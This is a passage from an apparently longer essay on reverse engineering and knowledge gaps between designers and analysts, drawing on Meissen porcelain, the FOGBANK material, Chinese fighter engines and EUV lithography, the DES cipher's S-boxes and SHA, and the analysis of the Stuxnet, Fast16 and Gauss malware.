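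Europeans first succeeded in making hard porcelain more than a century later, in Saxony. Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a mathematician and physicist, had studied how minerals behaved in great heat by focusing sunlight on them with large lenses and mirrors. He worked with Johann Friedrich Böttger, a young alchemist whom the Saxon ruler kept in custody because Böttger had claimed he could make gold. A laboratory note of 15 January 1708 lists seven test mixtures. One was clay alone, and the others combined clay with alabaster in proportions from 4 to 1 up to 9 to 1. After five hours in the kiln, the three containing the least alabaster were white and translucent. The royal factory at Meissen opened in 1710.

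The Saxons found this answer mostly through their own chemistry. The best evidence is that they used alabaster as the melting ingredient, while Chinese potters used a different rock. Analysts who had worked out the Chinese recipe from the pots would have looked for a rock similar to the Chinese one, and Meissen changed to such a rock only later. The Saxons could not have read the recipe either, because the French Jesuit François Xavier d'Entrecolles did not send home the first detailed description of the Chinese process until his letters of 1712 and 1722.

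The Chinese pots still helped, because they proved that such a material was possible and gave the experimenters something to compare their results with. But the experimenters made progress by studying how minerals melt. This resembles Red's advice to leave the alien computer alone for a while and work on other machines.

Vienna had its own hard porcelain by 1719, only about a decade after Meissen. Its factory hired workers away from Meissen, including Samuel Stöltzel, who knew how to prepare the clay. Europeans had owned Chinese porcelain for generations without learning to make it, but the Viennese factory succeeded within about a year of hiring people who already knew how.

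### A material that its own makers could not remake

In the matchlock and porcelain cases, the analysts lacked skills that the designers had. FOGBANK is a better test of process knowledge alone, because the analysts and the designers worked for the same government. FOGBANK is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads, and its composition and purpose are secret. US plants made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a program to refurbish one type, the W76, and needed more FOGBANK. Its engineers had the original material, the same physics and chemistry, and twenty more years of progress in instruments.

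GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what went wrong. NNSA had kept few records of how it made FOGBANK, almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA recognized the danger early and planned a new factory, tests at the pilot plant and a substitute material. But it dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made FOGBANK before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

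The new factory started about a year late. In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches and launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, but it still missed the September deadline. NNSA later announced that it had been making FOGBANK successfully since spring 2008. It completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, apparently because they count the substitute twice.

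Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the cause in a 2009 *Nuclear Weapons Journal* article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. The original process had left an impurity in the material, and the quality of the product depended on it. The original makers didn't know this, so they had never recorded or controlled the impurity. The new process removed more of it, which made the product worse. Once the engineers understood this, they could control the amount.

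The original makers could produce FOGBANK but couldn't explain why their process worked, so even perfect records would have left out the most important fact. The people who remade it ended up understanding it better than the original makers had.

In questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies that it forgot how to make the material. It blames the decision to close the old factory and says that retirements made it harder to start again. GAO's report also suggests that missing knowledge was only part of the problem. Managers set an unrealistic construction schedule and argued with the contractor about safety rules, and the factory's late start almost exactly matched the delay to the whole program. So the year and the $69 million are an upper limit on the time and money lost to missing knowledge. NNSA and GAO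 agree that losing experienced staff hurt the program.

### From Dreadnoughts to stealth fighters

FOGBANK is one material, and a modern weapon contains many materials and parts that each need their own process. Gilli and Gilli think this complexity is why imitation rarely works now. They report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The exact figures must depend on what counts as a component, but the number has clearly grown. Software has grown even faster. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015.

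More parts also mean more ways for parts to interfere with each other. A design with 300 components has 44,850 possible pairs (300 × 299 / 2), and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion, so a thousand times as many parts gives about a million times as many pairs. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and an analyst looking at a finished aircraft sees only the solutions. The Gillis note that a gap that is wrong by a tenth of a millimeter can matter in a modern jet engine.

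They think complexity hurts imitators in two ways. A country now needs very advanced industry and research to use a foreign design. The designer's knowledge also spreads less easily, because more of it is tacit and belongs to whole organizations. No single file that a spy could copy, and perhaps no single employee, contains everything a company has learned from decades of building engines.

The Gillis compare two attempts to catch up. Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 and made older battleships obsolete. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, less than three years later, although it had older piston engines instead of the *Dreadnought*'s turbines. The other case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, and the Gillis judged that the J-20 was still not its equal.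 The Diplomat's *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019) explains that they consider this a demanding test because China had foreign investment, enormous trade and extensive espionage in its favor. If modern imitation were easy, China should have managed it.

The comparison is imperfect evidence about complexity. Imperial Germany had some of the best steel and engineering firms in the world, while China in the early 1990s was far behind the United States in almost every relevant industry, so China might have needed longer even if fighters were simple. The two cases are also only loosely examples of reverse engineering, because Germany had no *Dreadnought* to take apart and China had no F-22.

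Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars the Gillis criticized, had warned that military technology might become "lootable" as it draws more on commercial technology, so that armed forces could quickly reverse engineer what other countries build. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in the same journal, and the Gillis replied, in *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz's warning and the Gillis' argument could both be right about different weapons. A small drone built from commercial chips and motors may be easy to copy even if a fighter engine isn't.

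Other researchers think that imitation has served China well. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) credits the revival of China's arms industry above all to foreign technology and the industry's growing ability to absorb it. It also cites a 1985 CIA assessment that stolen Western technology could save the Soviet Union up to two years on weapons research projects at an advanced stage and up to five on those at an early stage. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) likewise attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology as one of the strategy's limits.

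Jet engines are the clearest example of that difficulty. Turbine blades spin in gas that is hotter than the melting point of their metal, so they need special alloys, careful casting and tiny cooling channels. An analyst can cut a blade open and measure all this, but still has to learn how to cast thousands of blades without hidden defects. The need for reliability makes the job harder. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), even a 0.1 percent probability of failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. If that meant one failure in a thousand flights, the engine of an aircraft that flew 200 times a year would fail about once every five years.

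China had trouble even when the designer helped. In 1975 it bought a license from Rolls-Royce for the Spey, a British military jet engine. The deal included drawings and training, yet China didn't have a fully domestic version until the early 2000s. The delay was not all technical, because work lapsed for long periods, but Cheung and colleagues call the acquisition "painstaking and at times baffling". They contrast products with what they call know-how contracts, which gave Japanese and Korean firms blueprints, access to factories and exchanges of staff. Those firms became good at reverse engineering because they had already learned how such things are made.

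Events since 2019 support the Gillis' view that the process is slow, but lend less support to their view of how long the gap will last. The first J-20s flew with Russian engines. In 2021 China showed the aircraft with a domestic engine, the WS-10, which it had been developing since the 1980s. By 2023 it was flight-testing a more powerful one, the WS-15, and in 2024 it presented a second stealth fighter, the J-35. China now has a few hundred J-20s. Outsiders can't say how close these aircraft come to the F-22, because the figures needed to compare them are secret. But China has clearly solved much of the engine problem, after more than thirty years and a great deal of its own research.

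### A lithography machine in Shenzhen

The most advanced chips depend on a machine that may be even harder to copy than a fighter engine. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML told Reuters it has never sold one to a customer in China, and export controls now prevent it from doing so.

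In December 2025, however, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The report relies heavily on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said the machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It filled almost a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

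An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. Ordinary lenses absorb EUV, so mirrors have to guide it to the silicon, and even very good mirrors reflect only about 70 percent. After ten mirrors, about 2.8 percent of the light is left (0.7 to the power 10). If each mirror reflected 65 percent, only 1.3 percent would be left, less than half as much, so small manufacturing defects add up quickly. An analyst with an electron microscope can measure the mirrors' dozens of layers, each a few nanometers thick, but the measurements don't show how to deposit those layers evenly on an almost perfectly smooth surface. According to Reuters' sources, the prototype lagged mainly because the researchers couldn't get optics like those that the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML.

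The laboratory had parts to study, but it also had former ASML engineers, who built the prototype. Some had recently retired and worked under false names. The sources said that reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. China had offered signing bonuses of about $420,000 to $700,000 to attract chip experts from abroad, and its recruits included ASML's former head of light source technology. These engineers brought process knowledge, as Stöltzel did when he moved to Vienna. The prototype is therefore poor evidence of what outsiders could have learned from ASML's hardware alone.

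About 100 recent graduates did work from the hardware itself, taking apart components from EUV machines and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines while a camera filmed each desk. Those who reassembled a component got a bonus. Reassembly shows that someone knows how the pieces fit, but not that anyone could manufacture them. For its prototype, the project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and used restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon.

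*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still not produced any chips in August 2026. That October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source, which it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its power as 15 watts. ASML needed about 250 watts for large-scale production, so with the same optics, a 15-watt source would take roughly seventeen times as long to expose each wafer. Langdao Silex promised a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. They suspected that the announcements were partly meant to attract funding and to persuade the United States that export controls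 don't work.

ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long it takes to get from a prototype to commercial production. The company had its first working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips came only in 2019. At the same pace, a prototype finished in 2025 would lead to commercial chips in 2043. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) also uses ASML as a guide and takes the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of commercial-scale Chinese EUV production. It generalizes from only one company. China has some advantages that ASML lacked, since it knows that the approach works and can hire people who have done it before. But ASML could buy from the best suppliers in the world, and it now has about 5,100 suppliers.

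China's older machines face the same problem with parts. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that in July 2026 China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water to get finer patterns. James puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the leading Chinese model reportedly uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

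## When the designers know a theory the analysts do not: the DES cipher

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks used the cipher for decades. IBM designed it, and the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) published the full specification in March 1975, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. Any programmer can use the specification to write a version that works exactly like IBM's, without special materials or tacit skills. But IBM did not explain how it had chosen the numbers in eight tables at the center of the cipher. Outside experts studied the tables for about fifteen years before they understood the choice, because it depended on a way of breaking ciphers that they had not yet thought of.

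This makes DES an unusually clean example of a concept gap. The analysts faced no production gap and had every part of the cipher, and people on both sides later recorded what they had known and when.

### What the tables do

A block cipher uses a secret key to encrypt a message in pieces of a fixed size, and anyone with the same key can decrypt it. DES encrypts blocks of 64 bits (ones and zeros) with a 56-bit key. The method is public, so the secrecy of a message depends only on the key.

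DES mixes the key into the message with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two rows of bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 101 XOR 011 is 110. XORing with the same bits again restores the original, so anyone with the key can undo the mixing.

The cipher splits each block into two halves and repeats the same steps for sixteen rounds. In each round it expands one half from 32 bits to 48 by copying some of the bits, XORs the result with 48 bits of the key, and cuts it into eight groups of six. Each group goes through a lookup table called an S-box, which replaces the six bits with four. The first S-box, for instance, turns 000000 into 1110 and 000001 into 0000. The cipher then rearranges the resulting 32 bits, XORs them into the other half of the block, and swaps the halves.

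Without the S-boxes, every output bit would be an XOR of some message bits and some key bits. An attacker with a few messages and their encrypted versions could write this as simple equations and solve them for the key. So the security of DES depends heavily on the numbers in the S-boxes.

### Following a difference

An attacker cannot trace a single message far through DES, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis instead traces the difference between two messages. XORing both messages with the same key flips the same bits in each, so their difference stays the same. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters the first S-boxes without knowing the key.

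The S-boxes do change the difference, but they don't change it evenly. Suppose a tiny S-box takes three bits and returns two. There are four pairs of inputs that differ only in the last bit:

| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 001 | 10 and 01 | 11 |
| 010 and 011 | 11 and 00 | 11 |
| 100 and 101 | 00 and 11 | 11 |
| 110 and 111 | 01 and 11 | 10 |

Two bits allow four possible differences, so an even table would produce each once. This table produces 11 three times and 10 once, and it never produces 00 or 01.

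Suppose a toy cipher XORs a secret three-bit key into the message, looks up the result in this S-box, and XORs a second secret key into the output. The attacker can't see what enters or leaves the S-box, but XORing two encrypted messages cancels the second key and gives him the difference between the two S-box outputs. If the first key is 101 and he has the cipher encrypt 000 and 001, the difference is 11, which rules out only the keys 110 and 111. He then tries 010 and 011 and gets the difference 10. Only the last row of the table has that difference, so the S-box must have received 110 and 111, which leaves two of the eight possible keys, 100 and 101. A pair that differs in the middle bit, such as 000 and 010, shows which is correct.

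The common difference helps an attacker who sees only the input and final output of a cipher with many rounds. Whatever the key is, he can guess that the difference leaving this S-box is 11 and be right three times in four. Ten such guesses in a row will all be right for about 5.6 percent of pairs (0.75 to the power 10), compared with about one pair in a million for a perfectly even S-box (0.25 to the power 10). The attacker collects many pairs and notes which last-round keys would fit each one. The right key fits every pair that followed the predicted path, while the keys that fit the other pairs vary, so with enough pairs the right key has the highest count.

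The real S-boxes are uneven too. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from the first S-box. For one input difference, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences occur, and one of them occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. In an even table, each would occur for two. DES resists the attack because its designers limited this unevenness and made each difference spread quickly to other S-boxes.

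### What outsiders saw

In September 1976 NBS held a workshop on the mathematics of the proposed standard, with 42 participants from government, industry and universities. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that the participants soon agreed that the S-boxes were not random. Walter Tuchman of IBM said that his team had chosen them to make the cipher stronger. He said the team had unintentionally used classified design principles, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, had asked IBM not to reveal them.

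John Scantlin of the Lexar Corporation, a potential user of DES, said his company knew how the algorithm worked but not why. He feared that the S-boxes might hide a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness known only to its creator. "The more we carry forward our own analysis, the more uneasy we become," he told the workshop. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs wanted random S-boxes instead, and the historian David Kahn asked why IBM hadn't used them. Robert Morris, also of Bell Labs, thought well-designed S-boxes must be better than random ones, though the secrecy disturbed him. Most participants accepted IBM's explanation, but they had no way to test it.

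Lexar had discovered some of the design rules. Its analysts noticed that changing any one input bit of an S-box always changes at least two output bits, and that changing the two middle input bits together does too. In comments that NBS received in June 1977, the NSA confirmed that both were design criteria. But Lexar didn't know what the rules were for, and either a defense or a trapdoor could have produced the structure it found.

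The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) investigated a claim that the NSA had tampered with DES to create a trapdoor. It concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design but had "indirectly assisted" with the S-box structure. The public version gave no technical reason for that structure, so outsiders still had to take the explanation on trust, and the suspicion lasted. It was reasonable, and many cryptographers think a similar suspicion about a later random-number standard was justified.

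The critics did much better at judging the key length. Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie of Stanford argued that a 56-bit key was too short, because someone could build a machine to try all 72 quadrillion keys. They put the cost at $20 million, falling to $200,000 within ten years. The price fell more slowly than they predicted, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in under three days. Critics could judge the key length with only arithmetic and a forecast of chip prices, whereas judging the S-boxes required a theory they did not have.

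In the 1980s researchers found ways to attack shortened versions of DES, but none of their methods helped much against all sixteen rounds. Kaliski, Rivest and Sherman (1988) tested DES for certain gross algebraic weaknesses and found none, but their results did not clarify the purpose of the S-boxes.

### The rediscovery

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, began working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988. In the preface to their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), they write that the first version of their attack was motivated by FEAL, a faster and much weaker cipher from Japan. Bert den Boer had used some of the same ideas in 1988 to break a four-round version of FEAL, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published an attack that used the method to break the same version with only 20 chosen messages.

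The idea was much easier to discover on FEAL than on DES. Biham and Shamir's attack breaks FEAL's eight-round version with about 128 chosen messages, so a researcher with a rough form of the method could see it working, whereas the same rough method would have produced nothing on full DES. This history fits the advice in the dialogue about the alien computer to leave the mystery machine alone and work on related problems. It also fits Vaintrob's reply that crude theories can lead to better ones when they improve predictions along the way.

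In July 1990, Biham and Shamir reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that they could break DES with up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key. Their attack on all sixteen rounds was slower than trying every key. By 1992 they had an improved version that worked on the full cipher, but it needed about 140 trillion messages of the attacker's choice, all encrypted by a machine holding the secret key. A machine that encrypted a megabyte a second would take more than 35 years to encrypt them.

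Once they had the method, they could ask what would happen if the S-boxes were different. They applied the basic form of the attack to altered versions of DES and estimated how many pairs of messages it would need:

| S-boxes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| IBM's originals | about 140 quadrillion |
| Random, but with each row of a table containing every output once, as in DES | about 9 to 140 trillion in most cases |
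| Originals with one particular entry changed | about 140 billion |
| Every input difference producing all output differences equally often | about 1 billion |
| Completely random | about 1 million or fewer in most cases |

Changing one of the 512 entries in the eight S-box tables could make the attack about a million times easier. The attacker most wants two different inputs to the S-boxes to produce the same output. The next round then adds no new difference, and the attacker can repeat the same pattern every two rounds. In DES this takes at least three neighboring S-boxes acting together, and the best pattern works for about one pair in 234. With the changed entry, a single S-box can do it for one pair in 32. The basic attack needs the pattern to work seven times, and 234⁷ is about 1.1 million times 32⁷.

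So the workshop participants who wanted random S-boxes to fix a suspected weakness were asking for a weaker cipher. How much weaker depends on what they meant by random. Random S-boxes that still followed the visible rule about rows would have kept much of the cipher's strength, but not all of it.

Even researchers who had read about the attack could get the remedy wrong. After Biham and Shamir published their first results, several people proposed removing the unevenness by using S-boxes in which all output differences are equally common. Because those differences include zero, a single S-box would then make a difference vanish one time in sixteen. IBM's tables are less even overall, but they prevent a difference from vanishing in the places where that would help an attacker most. To explain the tables, researchers had to know that unevenness was dangerous and also work out how differences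 pass from one round to the next.

### What IBM had known

Shortly before Biham and Shamir sent their book to the publisher, Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, told them that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis in 1974. IBM called it the "T attack" internally. Coppersmith's 1994 article lists the design criteria and explains how they work against the attack.

One criterion is the rule Lexar had found, that changing one input bit must change at least two output bits. The rearrangement after the S-boxes sends those two bits to different S-boxes in the next round, so an attacker soon has to predict several S-boxes at once. Another criterion is that, of the 32 input pairs with a given nonzero difference, no more than eight may produce the same output difference. An attacker's prediction about an active S-box can therefore be right at most a quarter of the time.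 Lexar could find the first rule in the tables, but only someone thinking about pairs of messages could see its purpose.

Coppersmith writes that IBM kept the criteria secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many ciphers. Disclosure would have reduced the advantage the United States had over other countries. The critics had assumed that the designers kept the criteria secret to hide a flaw.

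Coppersmith was defending his own work, and says in the article that he naturally has strong opinions about it. But the results for altered S-boxes support him. If IBM had chosen the tables without knowing about the attack, they would be very unlikely to resist it so much better than random tables, or to weaken so much when one entry changes. Anyone can also check that the published tables meet the detailed criteria.

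Outsiders published the method sixteen years after IBM had it, and a little more than fifteen years after the full cipher became public. Biham and Shamir count eighteen years, up to when Coppersmith spoke publicly. The NSA may have been even further ahead of outsiders, since Tuchman's remark about classified principles suggests that the agency already knew them when IBM worked them out.

The idea's difficulty explains only part of this delay. In 1976 NBS knew of fewer than 50 cryptography researchers outside the NSA and found only elementary textbooks on the subject. A larger field might have discovered the attack sooner. IBM's team was also small, but it found the attack in the early 1970s, so outsiders could in principle have done the same. The NSA, by contrast, had a large staff working on ciphers full time, with access to each other's secret results. The delay shows how long a small public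 community needed to close this gap, but it is weaker evidence of how long analysts would need to find an idea that no human had ever had.

### A weakness the designers left

If the IBM team had simply been good at choosing strong tables, those tables should also have done well against attacks the team did not know about. Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric provided a test in 1993 with *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher*, which introduced an attack based on simple XOR relationships between the bits entering and leaving an S-box. A relationship that holds exactly half the time is useless to an attacker. If it holds much more or less often, the attacker can combine such relationships across the rounds and use many messages to work out key bits.

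In the fifth S-box, for example, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, when an even split would be 32. Shamir pointed out imbalances of this kind in 1985, and Matsui turned them into a systematic attack eight years later. Outsiders had again noticed a feature of the tables well before anyone knew how to use it.

The textbook *Applied Cryptography* says that the S-boxes are not optimized against linear cryptanalysis. Linear cryptanalysis needs about 9 trillion messages on average, and the attacker doesn't have to choose them. Twelve workstations recovered a DES key this way in 50 days. Few real attackers could collect so much data from one target, but the attack is clearly stronger than differential cryptanalysis.

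Coppersmith's account explains the weakness quite precisely. IBM had a rule that no single output bit should be too close to a simple XOR of input bits. As far as he remembered, IBM didn't use a stronger rule that also covered combinations of output bits, such as the one in the fifth S-box. The tables are therefore very strong against differential cryptanalysis, which IBM says it knew about, and only moderately strong against linear cryptanalysis. This is good evidence for his version of events, and it shows that the designers also had a concept gap. It is unknown whether the NSA shared this gap. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team had known, he refused to say.

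### One rotation in SHA

The NSA later gave outsiders a similar puzzle, and they solved it much faster. In 1993 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly NBS, issued a hash function called SHA. A hash function turns a message of almost any length into a short fingerprint, which for SHA is 160 bits long. People use fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a document, so it should be extremely hard to find a collision, which is a pair of messages with the same fingerprint. Finding one by trying messages at random takes about 2^80 attempts.

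Two years later NIST changed the standard slightly. It said the change corrected a technical weakness but did not say what the weakness was. In 1998, Chabaud and Joux published an explanation in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. Their attack on the original version would take about 2^61 steps, roughly half a million times fewer than random trials. The same method gave no advantage against the revised version, SHA-1.

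The only change was a rotation by one bit. SHA takes sixteen 32-bit words from the message and expands them to eighty by XORing earlier words together. In the original version, each bit of a new word depended only on the bits in the same position in earlier words. Chabaud and Joux were looking for small changes to a message that later changes would cancel out. They could treat the expansion as 32 identical small problems, each with only 65,536 possible inputs, and have a computer try them all. The revised version rotates each new word one bit to the left, so the 32 positions affect each other and the problem no longer splits into smaller ones.

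Outsiders needed three years for this, compared with more than fifteen for DES. By then differential cryptanalysis was public, and Chabaud and Joux's attack is closely related to it. Analysts also had two versions of SHA to compare, so they knew which part had worried the NSA. For DES, they had only the finished tables and no earlier draft showing what the designers had rejected.

Even so, nobody outside the NSA can be sure that researchers found its actual reason for withdrawing the original version of SHA. *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) describes the 1998 attack as only a partial explanation. Researchers later found considerably faster attacks, and the NSA may already have had one of those, or a better one, in 1995.

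## When the designer hides what the artifact does

IBM and the NSA kept quiet about the reasons for the design of the DES tables, but anyone could see what the cipher did. Some designers also hide what their artifacts do. People who write malware, software that spies on computers or damages them, expect security firms to analyze it and can make it hard to read. Analysts at those firms usually know as much about programming as its writers do, so malware is a fairly good test of how much difficulty concealment adds by itself.

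### Five months on Stuxnet

On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small security firm in Belarus, reported a program that copied itself between computers on USB sticks. Other firms later named it Stuxnet. The timeline in Falliere, O Murchu and Chien's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) shows that defenders could partly counter the program before they knew what it was for. The antivirus firm Symantec, where all three worked, added a detection specific to it on 13 July, and Microsoft patched the flaw that let it spread from USB sticks on 2 August. Symantec did not announce that Stuxnet attacked industrial equipment until 6 August, fifty days after the first report. The program could change the code in the small computers that control machinery and hide the change.

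Identifying the equipment took another three months. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control system security, got a copy on 26 August. According to the timeline he gave reporters (Langner 2010), he named Iran's nuclear program as the apparent target on 16 September, but was thinking mainly of the Bushehr power station. Ten days later he added the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz as a possibility.

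Symantec's analysts could read Stuxnet's code but didn't know what machines it was looking for, so they publicly asked for help. Rob Hulsebos, a Dutch expert on Profibus, a network that connects controllers to factory equipment, answered them. He later wrote about the security of such equipment in *Stuxnet Lesson*. Each type of Profibus device has a registered identification number. Once the analysts knew this, they could look up two numbers in Stuxnet that had meant nothing to them. The numbers belonged to frequency converters, which control the speed of electric motors.

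Symantec published this on 12 November, according to This Week in Security's *Symantec's W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010). The converters came from two makers, one in Finland and one in Tehran, and Stuxnet acted only if they were running motors at very high speeds. Symantec's *Stuxnet breakthrough* mentions that the United States restricts exports of some fast converters because they can help enrich uranium, but the firm did not name a target. It thought a conveyor belt in a packaging plant was an unlikely target and asked readers what else ran that fast.

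On 15 November, Langner published ways the code could destroy gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies nuclear programs, wrote in *Stuxnet worm targets automated systems for frequency converters* that Symantec had a legitimate case, though the target needed more confirmation. So it took analysts about five months after the first report to identify the right kind of machine, and no single group had all the knowledge it needed.

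The operators at Natanz were slow to notice the sabotage because Stuxnet hid its changes from them and showed them false readings. Falliere and colleagues thought that the attackers had probably finished their initial attack before anyone discovered the program. The concealment worked much better against operators, who had no reason to suspect their instruments, than against analysts who already knew they had malware.

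### The part that was missing

Stuxnet contained two attacks, for two models of Siemens controller. In November 2010 Symantec wrote that it could describe the purpose of all of Stuxnet's code, but the converters explained only one of the attacks. Langner considered the other far more sophisticated. On 13 November he thought its target might be a steam turbine at Bushehr. He connected it with centrifuges on 27 December, and Langner (2011) notes that Symantec confirmed this in February 2011.

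Symantec and Langner disagreed about whether this second attack could run. It needed a block of data that nobody could find, and Symantec assumed that its designers had deliberately disabled it. Langner found that implausible and suggested that the block might be part of the plant's own software. He didn't know whether the code had ever run at Natanz.

In February 2013 Symantec reported in *Stuxnet 0.5 missing link* that it had analyzed an older version of Stuxnet, in operation between 2007 and 2009, that contained the complete second attack. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5 disrupting uranium processing Natanz* explains that this version included the code for building the missing block, which had therefore come from Stuxnet after all. Symantec could now confirm that the attack closed valves that feed gas into the centrifuges. The older version also checked for an arrangement of equipment that matched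 the published layout of Natanz.

Here the analysts were held up more by code missing from their specimen than by concealment. Someone had submitted a complete copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but Symantec didn't identify it until more than five years later.

### Twenty years of Fast16

Analysts overlooked another sabotage program, Fast16, for even longer. Its developers built it in 2005. Its name appeared in a leaked NSA list in 2017, and that October someone uploaded a copy to the scanning service VirusTotal. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne noticed it there in 2019. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, tried for years to work out what it did, and succeeded only after they turned to AI for help.

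Fast16 secretly altered the results of high-precision calculations in other programs, but its code contained only short patterns for recognizing those programs, not their names. To identify them, SentinelLABS researchers searched a large collection of software from Fast16's period for the same patterns (*fast16*, 2026). Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and the strongest matches pointed to three engineering packages. In May 2026 Symantec confirmed one of the three, identified another target that wasn't among them, and concluded that Fast16 falsified simulations of nuclear explosions. Fast16 may have had one more target, which Symantec couldn't identify.

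The analysts of Stuxnet and Fast16 could see what the code did to numbers, but those numbers had meaning only in a centrifuge plant or a physics simulation. This difficulty arose because the designers knew the target much better than the analysts did, so the designers didn't have to create it on purpose.

### A part of Gauss that nobody has read

A program that attacks only one target has to recognize it, so it usually contains some description of the target for analysts to find. In August 2012, the Russian security firm Kaspersky announced that it had discovered an exception called Gauss, a spying program that collected passwords and bank logins and had infected more than 2,500 computers (Kaspersky, 2012). Its designers had encrypted one part of the program and left out the key.

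Gauss calculated the key from names it found on each computer, such as the names of installed programs. Gauss contained only a fingerprint of the right combination of names, made with a hash function like the ones in the SHA story. The hidden part stayed encrypted unless the names on a computer matched the fingerprint, and an analyst could not work backward from the fingerprint to the names.

Kaspersky's analysts understood this lock completely. They also learned something about the target, because Gauss checked only programs whose names began with an unusual character, such as "~" or a letter from an alphabet like Arabic or Hebrew. They tried millions of combinations without success. They published data from the program in Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* and asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help.

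Suppose the analysts had to guess one name of eight letters from an alphabet of 28. A computer testing a million names a second would try all 28⁸ possibilities, about 378 billion, in a little over four days. With twelve letters, it would need more than 7,000 years. A real name is easier to guess than random letters, but only if it is on a list the analysts have. If the program exists only at the target's office, its name won't be on any list.

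Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reports that Jens Steube, a well-known author of password-cracking software, released a free tool for cracking Gauss's encryption at the end of 2012. In April 2020, abc882, a user of that software's forum, was still asking whether anyone had succeeded (*What ever happened with Gauss?*, 2020). As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the decrypted contents. An intelligence agency might have read them without disclosing it. The designers could always read them, and perhaps the victim could too.

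Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky said in *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (Dark Reading, 2012) that the exact target might remain unknown even if someone decrypted Gauss's encrypted contents. Security firms could still detect and remove Gauss, so they reached the second of the five levels, countering the artifact, without being able to identify what its most carefully protected part did.

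The cryptographer Matthew Green suggested in Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) that Gauss's designers encrypted this part because analysts had read Stuxnet's unprotected code so quickly. That is a guess about motives, but it fits the dates. If he is right, analysts' success with Stuxnet may not predict how well they would do against designers who have learned from it.

### The constants in a random-number standard

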